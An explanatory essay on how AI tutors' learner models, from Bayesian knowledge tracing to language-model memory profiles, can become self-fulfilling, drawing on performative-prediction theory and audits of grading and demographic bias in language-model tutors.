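# Self-fulfilling learner models in AI tutoring and how to prevent them

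## How an AI tutor forms and uses a judgement of a student

An AI tutor is a computer program that teaches by setting a student work, judging the answers and choosing what comes next. To choose well, it needs some account of what the student already knows, called a learner model. The model includes anything the tutor stores or infers about the student and uses to make these choices. Any learner model will sometimes be wrong, and the student's later answers will often correct it. But a tutor that underestimates a student may set easier work that keeps the student at about the estimated level, which makes the estimate look correct. Such a learner model is called self-fulfilling.

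Researchers have built tutors of this general kind since the late 1970s. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) describes an early success, the Cognitive Tutors of Carnegie Mellon University, which about 150 American schools were using for algebra and geometry by 1999–2000. Mathematics tutors have since reached hundreds of thousands of students a year. The newest products are language-model tutors, which use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to explain, ask questions or grade.

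Old and new tutors work in the same cycle. The student answers a task, and a grader marks the answer right or wrong. An updating step then revises the estimate, the learner model's current value for the student's ability or for mastery of one skill. The task rule uses the new estimate to set the next task, hint or lesson, and the student answers again. In *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*, Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026) argue that every adaptive tutor since the mid-1990s has contained this loop. They add that whether the loop does damage in a particular product is an empirical question.

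San Pedro and Baker point out in *Knowledge Inference Models Used in Adaptive Learning* that a computer-adaptive examination looks similar to an AI tutor but has a different aim. The examination picks each question to measure the student's level, while the tutor picks each task to help the student learn and measures their level largely as a by-product.

### From an answer to an estimate

Updating the estimate of what a student knows after each answer goes by the name of knowledge tracing. The classic method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, treats a skill such as adding fractions as something a student either has or lacks, and keeps a running probability that the student has it. Four parameters drive the calculation for each skill:

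- already known: the chance that the student has the skill before the first problem
- learn: the chance that a student without the skill picks it up at any one problem
- guess: the chance that a student without the skill answers correctly anyway
- slip: the chance that a student with the skill answers wrongly anyway

Suppose the values are 0.4 for already known, 0.1 for learn, 0.2 for guess and 0.1 for slip, and the student's first answer is wrong. The student may have the skill and slip, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, or may lack it and fail to guess, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The chance that the student already had the skill is therefore 0.04 out of 0.52, or about 0.08. The student may also have learned the skill from the problem, so the method multiplies the remaining 0.92 by the learn value of 0.1 and adds the result. The new estimate is about 0.17.

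The tutor updates its estimate the same way after a right answer. The probability that the student has the skill and doesn't slip is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the probability that the student lacks the skill but guesses correctly is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The probability that the student has the skill, given a right answer, is therefore 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75, and the allowance for learning raises it to about 0.78. One answer moves the estimate from 0.4 to either 0.17 or 0.78, a large change based on very little evidence.

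The Cognitive Tutors keep giving a student problems from a section of the course until the estimate for every skill in that section reaches a mastery threshold, which Corbett and colleagues set at 0.95. With the parameters above, a student who answers every problem correctly moves from 0.4 to 0.78, 0.945 and 0.99, and passes at the third problem. If the first answer is wrong and the rest are right, the estimates are 0.17, 0.53, 0.85 and 0.97, and the student passes one problem later. *Adaptive Learning is Hard* (Pelánek, 2024), which draws on more than a decade of building a platform for Czech schools, describes the threshold as a balance between making students practise what they already know and moving them on too soon.

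Several features of the method can make its estimates wrong. The designers fit the parameters, including the starting value of 0.4, to the answers of earlier students. In the standard version, these parameters vary by skill but are the same for every student. Corbett and colleagues partly address this by starting each section with a small set of problems that everyone must do, then adjusting all four parameters to each student's record of errors. Only the first attempt at a problem counts, and, as San Pedro and Baker note, a request for help counts as evidence that the student does not know the skill. The method therefore treats a careful student who checks a hint before answering the same as one who is lost. It also assumes that students never forget a skill they have learned.

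The meaning of the resulting number is also not always clear. An estimate of 0.8 may express the tutor's uncertainty, such as an 80 per cent chance that Jane can add fractions, or a degree of knowledge, such as Jane knowing 80 per cent of a list of vegetable names in a foreign language. Pelánek observes that models that separate the two exist but are not commonly used. The most common models also use only whether each answer was right, although response times and the student's specific wrong answers are often available and could distinguish a slip from a misunderstanding.

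Later methods replace the four parameters with a neural network. Deep knowledge tracing uses a student's whole sequence of answers across all skills to predict the chance of success on each future item. Recent versions predict better than the classic method, according to San Pedro and Baker, but they have no slip or guess value for a teacher or auditor to look up. Pelánek considers such black-box models highly risky for this purpose because of biases in their training data.

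### From an estimate to the next task

A mastery threshold is already a simple task rule: more of the same until 0.95, then something new. Many tutors also adjust the difficulty of each task, and for that they need a prediction of how a given student will do on it. The usual starting point is the one-parameter logistic formula, also known as the Rasch model:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

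Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and a student's chance of answering correctly depends only on the gap between them. The chance is 50 per cent when they are equal, 73 per cent when ability is one unit above difficulty, and 88 per cent when it is two units above.

A task rule can use this formula in reverse, starting from a target success rate and working out how difficult the tasks should be. Suppose the designers want students to get three answers in four right, so that the work is neither discouraging nor dull. A 75 per cent chance of success corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 units, so the rule sets tasks 1.1 units below the student's estimated ability, because the tutor cannot measure true ability directly. If the student's true ability is one unit above the estimate, the student will get about 89 per cent of these tasks right instead of 75. In a tutor that records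 only right and wrong answers, those extra successes are the only evidence that the estimate is too low.

The updating step determines how quickly that evidence changes the estimate. In the simpler of the two updating methods that Kamalov and colleagues simulate, the estimate moves by 0.2 times the difference between the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and the predicted chance of success. If the prediction was 75 per cent, a right answer raises the estimate by 0.05 and a wrong one lowers it by 0.15, so three right answers cancel one wrong one. The estimate for a student who succeeds at exactly the target rate therefore stays the same on average, whatever the reason for that rate.

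The language-learning company Duolingo runs a system of this type called Birdbrain. Its engineers explain in IEEE Spectrum's *How Duolingo’s AI Learns What You Need to Learn* that Birdbrain predicts how likely a learner is to get an exercise right, and revises its estimates of both the learner and the exercise each time someone completes one. Another program uses the predictions to assemble the next lesson. Duolingo's Klinton Bicknell told IndiaAI that the company aims for exercises of intermediate difficulty, on the view that easier or harder ones teach little.

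### What changes with a language model

In a conventional algebra tutor, grading is nearly mechanical because the program can check each step against rules for solving the problem. A language-model tutor can accept an explanation in the student's own words, but a language model must then judge whether it is correct. Kamalov and colleagues treat this grader as a channel between the student's answer and the tutor's estimate of the student. The estimate depends on the answer only through the mark, so if the model marks a correct answer wrong because of its phrasing, the estimate falls as much as it would after a real mistake. These errors may affect some students more than others.

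A tutor built on a language model may have no numerical estimate of the student's ability. Knowledge tracing was designed for separate questions with right and wrong answers, and a conversation is harder to divide up that way. According to *CogEvo-Edu* (2025), which proposes a tutor made of several cooperating models, current language-model tutors usually approximate the student's state by keeping a long stretch of the conversation in the model's input or by summarising earlier dialogue, sometimes adding a simple user profile. The model infers from this text how much the student understands and adjusts its next explanation to match.

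Some AI tutors store numerical estimates of a student's mastery. *IntelliCode* (David and Ghosh, 2025) describes a programming tutor that keeps these estimates in one central record, along with misconceptions, review schedules and signs of engagement. The tutor's language-model components share this record. In *DeepTutor*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead use a written profile, which they prefer to coarse mastery scores. The profile contains a summary of past sessions, a list of the student's recurring confusions and knowledge gaps, and the tutor's reflections on its own teaching. After each session, three language-model programs search the records of earlier sessions and revise the profile. The tutor uses the profile to adapt its explanations, giving a beginner step-by-step derivations and a proficient student a short summary. It also uses the profile to set practice questions that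 target the listed gaps.

Under Bayesian knowledge tracing, anyone can calculate how one right answer changes an estimate of 0.17. No equation determines how much one right answer should change a sentence such as "struggles with the chain rule", because that depends on how the language model next rewrites the profile. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems with long-term memory, makes the same distinction between tutors whose records follow a knowledge-tracing model and tutors whose records follow whatever the system observes. It finds that checks on what goes into the record are missing.

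### What current products remember

Khanmigo, the language-model tutor that the non-profit Khan Academy launched in 2023, works alongside an older practice system that records which skills each student has mastered. At first the tutor had access to the problem on the student's screen but no automatic access to the student's past performance. Between October 2025 and April 2026, Khan Academy tested giving the tutor more information about the student. Adding a summary of the student's recent right and wrong answers raised the rate at which students solved the next problem without help by 3.4 per cent, across 608,000 tutoring conversations. Pointing out prerequisite skills that the student had not mastered, and offering a short review, raised that rate by 2.7 per cent across 1.36 million conversations. Adding the previous 24 hours of conversation about the same skill made students engage more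 actively.

These results are a good reason not to treat a tutor's memory as only a hazard. However, they concern the next problem in the same session, averaged over all students, so they don't show how students with a wrong record fare over a term. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that about 15 per cent of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it, so for most of these students the judgement that matters is the mastery record in the practice system. That record stayed on students' accounts when Khan Academy redesigned the site in 2026.

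OpenAI describes no comparable record of skills in ChatGPT's study mode, which gives questions and hints instead of direct answers. It says that lessons are matched to the user's level using memory of previous chats and questions that assess skill. OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* lists learning goals, preferred explanation style and topics already studied as examples of what the system may remember, and advises users to state their level in the first message. Study mode also works with memory switched off. With memory on, the system continually updates a summary of the information about the user that it identifies as relevant. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that users can read and correct this summary, but that it may not include everything the system can draw on.

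Sparky, the assistant in the school product Flint, saves short written memories. Flint (2026) lists teaching or learning goals, study methods, communication preferences, and hobbies that can supply examples. None of these is a grade or an ability score. But if a student once asks for simpler explanations and Sparky stores that as a preference, the note could lower the level of later lessons just as a low estimate of ability would. Flint's explicit judgements of students appear in the analysis that goes to the teacher after each submitted session. The analysis sets out strengths and areas for improvement, and Flint advertises that teachers can turn the gaps into the next activity with one click.

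### Where a judgement can sit

A tutoring system can therefore store judgements of the same student in different places, and what it takes to change a judgement depends largely on where it is stored. Duolingo has examples of each place.

Birdbrain updates its numerical estimate of a student after every answer, so if the estimate is too low, the student can raise it on the next exercise.

A tutor that places a learner in a curriculum makes that decision once. Duolingo's placement test gives new users questions of varying difficulty and then starts them at a specific point in the curriculum, as Interactions' *the ConversAItion* reports. Their answers to later exercises do not change the placement unless the designers have provided a retest or an option to skip ahead. In a school, changing a placement may require a teacher's intervention or a timetable change.

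The remaining kind is written notes and labels. Duolingo also offers spoken practice with Lily, a language-model character. Duolingo explains that after each call, a language model extracts facts about the user from the transcript and adds them to a list, which becomes part of Lily's instructions for the next call. The company's examples are harmless (two dogs, a degree in architecture, a liking for tacos). The instructions also include the learner's level on the Common European Framework of Reference, the standard scale for language ability, as a short label such as A2, and Lily adjusts the conversation to that level.

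A label can spread further than a number because people can read it too. SchoolAI, another classroom product, introduced "Smart Groups" for the 2026–27 school year. *Smart classrooms, stronger districts* (Petitpas, 2026) describes them as clustering students by where they are in their learning so that a teacher can take the right small group aside. Once a teacher has acted on such a grouping, the judgement also exists outside the software. A run of right answers may then raise the tutor's estimate within minutes without changing the student's group or the teacher's impression of the student.

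## When a judgement about a student is self-fulfilling

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with the story of an invented bank. The Last National Bank is sound in 1932, until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queues alarm other depositors, and within two days the bank is insolvent. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that changes how people behave in a way that makes the belief come true. He called the result "a reign of error", because the outcome hides the mistake and anyone who spread the rumour can point to the failed bank as proof that they were right all along.

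The definition needs a small adjustment for an AI tutor. Suppose a tutor underestimates Jane, who can already add fractions, and gives her a month of easier work. The forecast that goes with the low estimate, that Jane belongs on easier work and will finish the term at a lower level, can then come true, even though she could add fractions on the first day. The estimate is self-fulfilling if acting on it brings her to about the level expected of a student who really had been behind at the start.

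### Why a judgement and an outcome may agree

A low estimate followed by a low result is weak evidence that the judgement was self-fulfilling. *Teacher Expectations* (Jussim, 2007) gives three reasons why students may confirm what their teachers expect of them.

Teachers' expectations can match students' later achievement for three reasons. The first is accuracy. The teacher judged the student correctly, and the student would have done equally well or badly whatever the teacher believed. Jussim attributes most of the link between teachers' expectations and students' later achievement to accuracy. The second is bias in the teacher's later ratings. A teacher may give an essay a better mark if it comes from a student they overestimate than if it comes from one they underestimate, although neither student has learned any more or less. The third is the self-fulfilling prophecy, the only case in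 which the teacher's belief changes the teaching and, through it, what the student achieves.

In an AI tutor, arithmetic alone can produce the second pattern. Under Bayesian knowledge tracing, a correct answer that raises one student's mastery estimate from 0.4 to 0.78 raises another's from 0.1 to only 0.4. Two students with the same knowledge and the same answers can therefore have different mastery records for some time. A language-model grader could add a bias that is harder to calculate if it reads a note such as "struggles with fractions" before marking an ambiguous answer.

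For this reason, the tutor's own record cannot show whether the tutor's estimate changed what the student learned. The type of test matters too. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, a philosophical analysis, points out that a teacher's expectations can influence the mark for an essay but can do little to influence the score on fifty multiple-choice questions with an agreed answer key.

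### A counterfactual test

To tell a self-fulfilling judgement from one that is merely accurate, we need to know what would have happened under a different judgement. Suppose a tutor starts with a low estimate of one student and a high estimate of another, identical student. It teaches both for a term, and then both take the same test, which the tutor neither chooses nor marks. If the student with the high estimate now knows more, the estimates were self-fulfilling. If both know the same amount, the estimates made no difference to learning. If the student with the low estimate knows more, the estimates were self-defeating.

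This test adapts a definition from *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011), which requires that changing the belief would change the outcome. No two students are identical, so in practice researchers compare randomly formed groups.

The test also avoids a problem with Merton's definition, which requires the original belief to be false. Suppose a student would score 50 per cent after a term of easy work and 80 per cent after a term of hard work, and the tutor sets hard work if it predicts a score above 65 per cent and easy work otherwise. A prediction of either 50 or 80 per cent would come true, so neither is false. Biggs therefore refers to "false or arbitrary" beliefs. A belief is arbitrary if a different belief could have taken its place and led to a different reality.

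A tutor's estimate may also affect students directly, if they can see it. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) found in a five-condition experiment that showing people erroneous algorithmic scores of themselves moved their behaviour towards those scores. The pattern was consistent with anchoring, the tendency to drift towards a number you have just seen. If a tutor displays its estimates, the two students in the test should see them as they normally would, because the display is part of the treatment.

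The counterfactual test misses cases where a prediction causes an outcome that would have happened anyway. Suppose easy work holds a student back, but the student would have fallen equally far behind after missing several weeks of school. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* classes the prediction that led to the easy work as self-fulfilling because its use actually caused the outcome, just as a careless bonfire causes a forest fire even if lightning would soon have started another. The counterfactual test is still acceptable for measuring how much students lose, since this student would have lost as much without the prediction.

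### Predictions that change what they predict

Computer scientists study the same problem under the name performative prediction. A prediction is performative if the decisions people base on it change the outcome being predicted. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues defined the idea mathematically in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In one of their examples, a bank judges a loan applicant to be risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. The term also covers predictions that make themselves wrong, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains.

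When a model's predictions stop fitting, developers usually retrain it on newer data. But the old model helped shape those data. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own use creates, so retraining returns the same model.

"Performative Prediction" gives the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction, and the same arithmetic works for students. Suppose that, without any predictions, 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B would pass a course, and that for every 10 points a prediction is above or below 50 per cent, acting on it moves the pass rate 3 points in the same direction from that original level. A model fitted to the original results predicts 60 per cent for group A and 40 per cent for group B, so acting on its predictions moves the pass rates to 63 and 37 per cent. After retraining, the model predicts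 63 and 37 per cent, and the pass rates move to 63.9 and 36.1. With further retraining, they settle at about 64.3 and 35.7 per cent, where predictions and results agree.

At that point the predictions are correct on average for both groups, yet using the model has widened the gap between them from 20 points to almost 29. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data developers receive never give them reason to question the model. They stress that another model might still do better.

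In this example, minimising prediction error widens the gap further. The average squared error is lowest when the predictions are 75 and 25 per cent. The pass rates then become 67.5 and 32.5 per cent, so the predictions are too extreme. But the average squared error still falls, from 0.230 at the stable point to 0.225, because outcomes further from 50 per cent are easier to predict. A model can reduce its error by changing people's outcomes, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering, as well as by learning about them. A company that chose between tutors only by how well they predicted results after deployment could therefore choose the one that pushed students' results further apart.

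Ordinary retraining also often leads to a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to one if the measure of error is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the model. In the example above, each round removes 70 per cent of the remaining distance to the stable point. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends convergence to a broad class of continuously learning algorithms whose average error ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. Accuracy checks may not reveal that a model has influenced the data. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a predictor can shape the data while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, meaning that no efficient procedure can tell them apart.

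These theorems concern models fitted to many people. They apply most directly when a company refits its tutor's parameters, such as the chance of learning a skill from one problem, to answers from students the tutor has taught. The estimate for a single student changes faster, after every answer, and the theorems do not show where it will settle. The idea of a stable point still applies, because a student who succeeds at exactly the tutor's target rate keeps the same estimate, even if harder work would have taught them more.

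### Other ways for an estimate to go wrong

Many wrong estimates have little effect on learning. For example, a tutor may underestimate a new student's grasp of decimals and set ten easy problems, which the student finishes in a few minutes before moving on.

Other estimates are slow to update. Suppose a tutor that aims for 75 per cent success raises its estimate by 0.05 after a right answer and lowers it by 0.15 after a wrong one. If the estimate starts one unit too low on the ability scale and the student's ability stays constant, the tutor will take about 23 answers on average to halve the error. That may take an afternoon or a fortnight, depending on how often the student uses the tutor, but the estimate is moving towards the student's true ability.

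Lock-in occurs when a tutor misjudges a student and then treats the student in a way that keeps the judgement from being corrected. It depends on what evidence reaches the tutor, and it can occur without any loss of learning. For example, if a student has learned algebra from an older sister but the tutor never sets any, the tutor's low estimate for algebra will stay low. A student can also lose learning without lock-in. After a month of work that is too easy, the student may be a month behind by the time a class test reveals the mistake. The estimate was then self-fulfilling for a while but never locked in.

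Some judgements have both properties. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* gives a medical example in which doctors expect a poor outcome for a patient in a coma and withdraw life support. The patient's death fits the prognosis, and nobody can find out whether the prognosis was wrong.

Correct adaptation is the hardest of these to recognise from a tutor's logs. A student who hasn't mastered multiplication practises it before starting long division, and finishes the term behind the rest of the class. The logs would show the same low estimate, easier work and low result for a student held back by mistake. The counterfactual test separates the two because raising the estimate would help the student held back by mistake, but the student who still needs multiplication would learn no more from long division, and perhaps less.

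### The argument in five premises

The case for worrying about self-fulfilling estimates in AI tutors rests on five premises:

- ERROR: some of the tutor's judgements are wrong in a consistent direction, and for some students that direction is too low.
- TREATMENT: the tutor acts on these judgements, for example by setting easier work.
- EFFECT: the treatment changes what the students learn, bringing it closer to the judgement.
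- NO SELF-CORRECTION: the answers that follow do not expose the error.
- PERSISTENCE: nothing outside the tutor, such as a teacher or an examination, corrects the judgement in time.

If all five premises hold for the same students, those students will learn less than they would have under a correct estimate, and the tutor's records will make the low estimate look right. The first three are enough to make a judgement self-fulfilling. The last two determine whether the loss lasts long enough to matter, for instance until the class has moved on or the school has decided who takes the advanced course.

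ERROR specifies a consistent direction because mistakes that are equally likely in either direction tend to cancel out over many answers. NO SELF-CORRECTION matters because, as Jussim notes, a teacher's inaccurate expectations do not fulfil themselves if the teacher readily corrects them in response to new information.

*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* uses a thought experiment to show how a treatment can remove that information. A software bug makes a city's crime forecasts random. One police captain sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots, where they record extra crime, so the forecasts seem good. Another captain uses the forecasts only to share out the difficult patrols fairly and keeps the number of officers in each area the same. Recorded crime then fails to match the forecasts, which gives this captain a reason to investigate.

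The argument fails if any one of its five premises is false. If each premise held for half of all students, independently of the others, all five would hold for only about 3 per cent. In practice the premises are unlikely to be independent. A language-model grader that misreads a student's phrasing will probably do so again on the next task, so the fault that lowered the estimate also hides evidence that the estimate is too low. Designers can still protect students by reliably making just one premise false.

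### Four hard cases

Some low estimates prompt help that makes them wrong. Many American school districts use early warning systems, which estimate each student's chance of graduating so that the district can direct help to those at risk. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) observes that if the help works, the students graduate and the original predictions appear inaccurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) similarly contrasts two hospital models. A high predicted risk of readmission may lead to follow-up care that prevents the readmission, while a high predicted risk of death may lead doctors to withdraw treatment, which can cause the death.

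A tutor has the same choice. It can respond to a low estimate with easier tasks, or with extra explanation followed by tasks at the class's normal level. If the extra explanation works, TREATMENT holds but EFFECT fails, because the student's learning moves away from the judgement. ERROR may fail too, since the student may really have been behind.

A high estimate can be self-fulfilling in a welcome way, as when a tutor overestimates a student and sets demanding work, and the student rises to it. This case passes the counterfactual test, so the definition has to include it. The argument about harm does not apply, because the error is in the student's favour. Other students may still lose out if the high estimate also brings this one a larger share of a teacher's limited time.

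Accuracy does not distinguish harmful self-fulfilling predictions from welcome ones. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that used to give radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer. It now treats only the patients a model expects to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose it die sooner. The model still correctly predicts which patients will live longer, and the difference in survival has grown. If the hospital had previously treated nobody, the predictions would also have held up, but because the treated patients lived longer than before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that judging a model by its accuracy may also lead a hospital to withdraw one that helps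 patients. A school could make the same mistake with a tutor whose low estimates of students turn out wrong because the tutor acted on them and helped the students improve.

A student can keep learning even while the estimate of their ability stays wrong. Kamalov and colleagues analyse a simplified mathematical model in which the grader marks some of a student's right answers wrong. If the error rate is below a critical value, the student gets easier tasks than an equally able classmate, but the tasks are still within the range where learning takes place, so the student's ability keeps growing. Above that value, the tasks fall outside the range and ability declines. In this model, all tasks within the range teach equally well, so below the critical value EFFECT is missing even if the other four premises hold. Real tasks are unlikely to have such a sharp boundary, and the student may learn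 a little less. The low estimate could also do harm if a school used it to form classes, which would be a new TREATMENT with its own EFFECT.

The last case begins with a true estimate. In September a student cannot solve linear equations, so the tutor sets arithmetic. By November the student is ready to learn equations, but the tutor's task rule still leads it to set arithmetic because the estimate for equations is low. That estimate remains true because nobody has taught the student equations, so an auditor who compared the tutor's estimates with students' current knowledge would find no fault. If ERROR refers only to what the student knows now, it is missing here, and Merton's definition would exclude the case. The counterfactual test would include it, because a higher estimate would have led to equations and more learning. The tutor wrongly treats "cannot yet solve equations" as "should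 not yet learn them", so the five-premise argument covers this student only if ERROR includes wrong judgements about what a student is ready to learn.

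## What AI tutors get wrong, and about which students

In a conventional adaptive tutor, the task rule makes TREATMENT true by design. A language-model tutor has no explicit rule to inspect, so researchers present it with students who differ in one respect and compare what it does. ERROR is harder to establish for either kind of tutor because researchers must show that the tutor consistently underestimates some students.

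### How good an estimate is after ten answers

Models can now predict a student's next answer fairly well even when that student's record is short. *CaRe-KT* (Mohammadi, Berahmand and colleagues, 2026) describes a knowledge-tracing system that makes this prediction from the student's own record and the records of other students who worked on related questions. The paper measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 50 points out of 100. With up to 200 past answers per student, the system scored between 78.5 and 80.6 on data from a university database course, school mathematics and geography practice. Cutting each student's record from the latest 100 answers to the latest 10 lowered the score by between 0.56 and 0.99 points. On the mathematics and geography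 data, the system did better with 10 answers than any rival model in the comparison did with 100.

A real first session is harder for the system than this test, because the ten answers were each student's most recent and may not resemble a newcomer's first attempts. The system also relied heavily on other people's records. Removing them lowered its score on the geography data by 7.7 points, far more than removing 90 of the student's own answers did. A student who learns differently from others with similar records will therefore tend to get an estimate that fits the others better.

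AUC also measures only ranking. If a model lowered every prediction by 20 percentage points, its AUC would stay the same, but a tutor with a mastery threshold of 0.95 would not let any student move on. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore recommend checking the predicted probabilities against actual results before a tutor compares them with a fixed threshold.

Measures that do take the size of errors into account can still fail to reveal that a tutor has badly misjudged a small group of students. Suppose 1,000 students each have an 80 per cent chance of answering their next question correctly. A tutor predicts 80 per cent for 950 of them and 60 per cent for the other 50. Its average squared error is 0.162, compared with 0.160 if it had judged everyone correctly. An evaluator who saw only that average would have little reason to check whether some students had been misjudged.

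Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, looked for groups of this kind. They trained four neural knowledge-tracing models on 15.9 million answers from the mathematics platform Eedi, whose records show which students qualify for free school meals or similar support, a common British measure of poverty. All four predicted the answers of eligible students less well than those of other students, by 1.8 to 2.3 AUC points. The most accurate model had the largest gap. It was the only one that represented the difficulty of each question, and when the researchers removed that component, its accuracy advantage and extra bias disappeared. Two standard methods of reducing bias left the gap essentially unchanged wherever they preserved accuracy.

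The pattern did not appear among Open University students, for whom the models predicted equally well whether or not they came from deprived areas. A lower AUC means only that a model is worse at telling a group's right answers from its wrong ones, not that it underestimates the group. The Eedi results are therefore good evidence that errors are unevenly distributed across groups, but they don't show whether those errors run in the direction ERROR requires.

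### Right answers marked wrong

Marking a right answer wrong can only lower the tutor's estimate of what a student knows. Kamalov and colleagues tested whether language-model graders make this mistake more often when a student writes in second-language English. They wrote 40 correct answers to short questions in mechanics, energy, quantitative reasoning and basic science, then rewrote each with missing articles, wrong tenses and similar features while keeping the science the same. Three small open models graded both versions, with instructions to judge understanding and ignore grammar.

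None of the three models rejected a correct answer in standard English. Qwen2.5-7B rejected two of the 40 second-language versions (5 per cent), and Phi-4-mini and Mistral-7B rejected none. If a grader's occasional mistakes were equally likely on either version, two mistakes would both fall on the same version half the time, which is what the reported p-value of 0.5 means. On its own, the result is no evidence of bias.

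Second-language wording also seems to lower the graders' confidence slightly but regularly. Each model assigns a probability to the verdict "correct", and Qwen's average fell from 0.993 for the standard versions to 0.939 for the second-language ones (p = 0.043), though the two rejected answers could account for much of that fall. The consistency across items is stronger evidence. Qwen's confidence was lower for the second-language version on 95 per cent of the items, and Phi-4-mini's on 98 per cent, although Phi-4-mini's average moved by only 0.001. Such a shift would change a mark only when an answer was already borderline, and all 40 answers here were clearly correct. Students who are still learning a topic probably give more borderline answers.

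Kamalov and colleagues fairly call this a pilot measurement. The models also accepted wrong answers more often than they rejected correct ones. They graded 20 wrong answers in both versions and accepted them in 14 of 120 gradings, whereas they rejected correct answers in only 2 of 240. Mistral-7B accepted between 25 and 30 per cent of the wrong answers. A tutor with that grader would overestimate far more students than it underestimated.

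Larger models penalize writing style more clearly in some kinds of work. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, had two open models of about 70 billion parameters grade 60 good answers and three rewritten versions of each, with instructions to disregard style. In essays, non-native phrasing lowered scores by 1.35 points out of 10 with one model and 0.90 with the other, and informal language lowered them by 1.90 and 1.20. In mathematics and programming, most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. A tutor that asks for the value of *x* is therefore much less prone to this bias than one that asks a student to explain or argue.

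The bias can also favour second-language writers. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) reports that an earlier study by Liu, Qi and Lu found a model more lenient than human raters towards Chinese, French, German and Spanish writers, and most lenient towards the Germans.

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) reports that about 93 per cent of a language model's feedback on real students' statistics exams contained no errors. Thirty errors concerned correct answers (roughly 2.6 per cent of all correct answers), and only some of the thirty involved rejecting the answer. Some questions supplied an intermediate value for students who had failed the previous step, and in several cases the model marked students wrong for using it. That fault could affect only students who had already lost marks, so it would lower a learner model's already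 low estimates of them.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results on the scoring of short written answers. Generative models agreed with human scorers less well than an older type of language model, by 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the tasks that people found easiest to score were among the hardest for the models, so a teacher cannot safely predict where an AI grader will fail from how easy the answers look to mark.

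*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms in which supervising tutors found factual errors in only 5 of 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's model for teaching. But a tutor can explain fractions without a mistake and still misjudge how much a particular student understands.

### How a description of the student changes the teaching

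A language model may also judge a student before they have answered anything, based on what it knows or infers about who they are. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) asked nine models to choose or write an explanation for a student, given one fact such as the student's income, sex, disability or religion. The level of the explanation varied with all of these, most with income and disability and least with sex and race. For GPT-4o, the direction depended on the task. It chose easier news articles for female students than for male ones, and harder articles for disabled students than for able-bodied ones. Both patterns reversed when it wrote its own explanations.

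Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, extended this method to fuller descriptions. They invented 100 Indian and 100 American science and engineering students, each described by a combination of features such as income, disability, type of college, caste or race, and, for the Indian students, the language of their schooling. The descriptions contained no information about performance. Four models then chose or wrote explanations for these students. The researchers measured the written explanations with readability formulas, which convert word and sentence length into an American school grade.

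All four models gave more complex explanations to students with high incomes. Single features made modest differences. GPT-4o-mini, for example, wrote at grade 11.2 for high-income Americans and 10.6 for low-income ones, and at 11.3 for able-bodied Americans and 10.6 for disabled ones. But disadvantages added up, and the gap between the most and least privileged combinations of features reached 2.55 grades. Three of the four models gave simpler explanations to Indian students schooled in Hindi or a regional language than to those schooled in English, although every prompt was in English and included none of the students' writing. Caste and race made no significant difference in most comparisons. GPT-OSS-20B wrote more complex explanations for disabled Indian students than for able-bodied ones.

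Readability is an imperfect measure of an explanation's level, because short sentences can express a difficult idea, and some students will learn more from them. But simpler wording can also leave less room for content. In one pair of explanations, Qwen 2.5-32B was given a problem about the phase angle in an electrical circuit. For a high-income student at an elite institute, it went straight to the calculation. For a disabled, low-income student from a rural area, it began by explaining what a lamp and a capacitor do, and reached its length limit before it got to the advanced steps.

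Simpler explanations only imply a lower judgement of the student. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested such judgements directly. Six models, in the role of an experienced school counsellor, used a four-point scale to answer questions about invented students' potential, whether remedial or advanced classes would suit them, and what careers to expect. Each case appeared with 14 stated identities and once with just "a student", for 243,000 answers in all.

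The models' answers differed significantly from those for the unlabelled student in 111 of 756 combinations of identity, topic and level of detail (about 15 per cent). Income mattered most. When given only the student's identity, the models rated low-income students' prospects after graduation 0.59 points lower than the unlabelled student's, and affluent students' prospects 0.39 points higher. They also steered affluent students towards advanced classes more often, which is the closest any of these audits comes to a placement decision.

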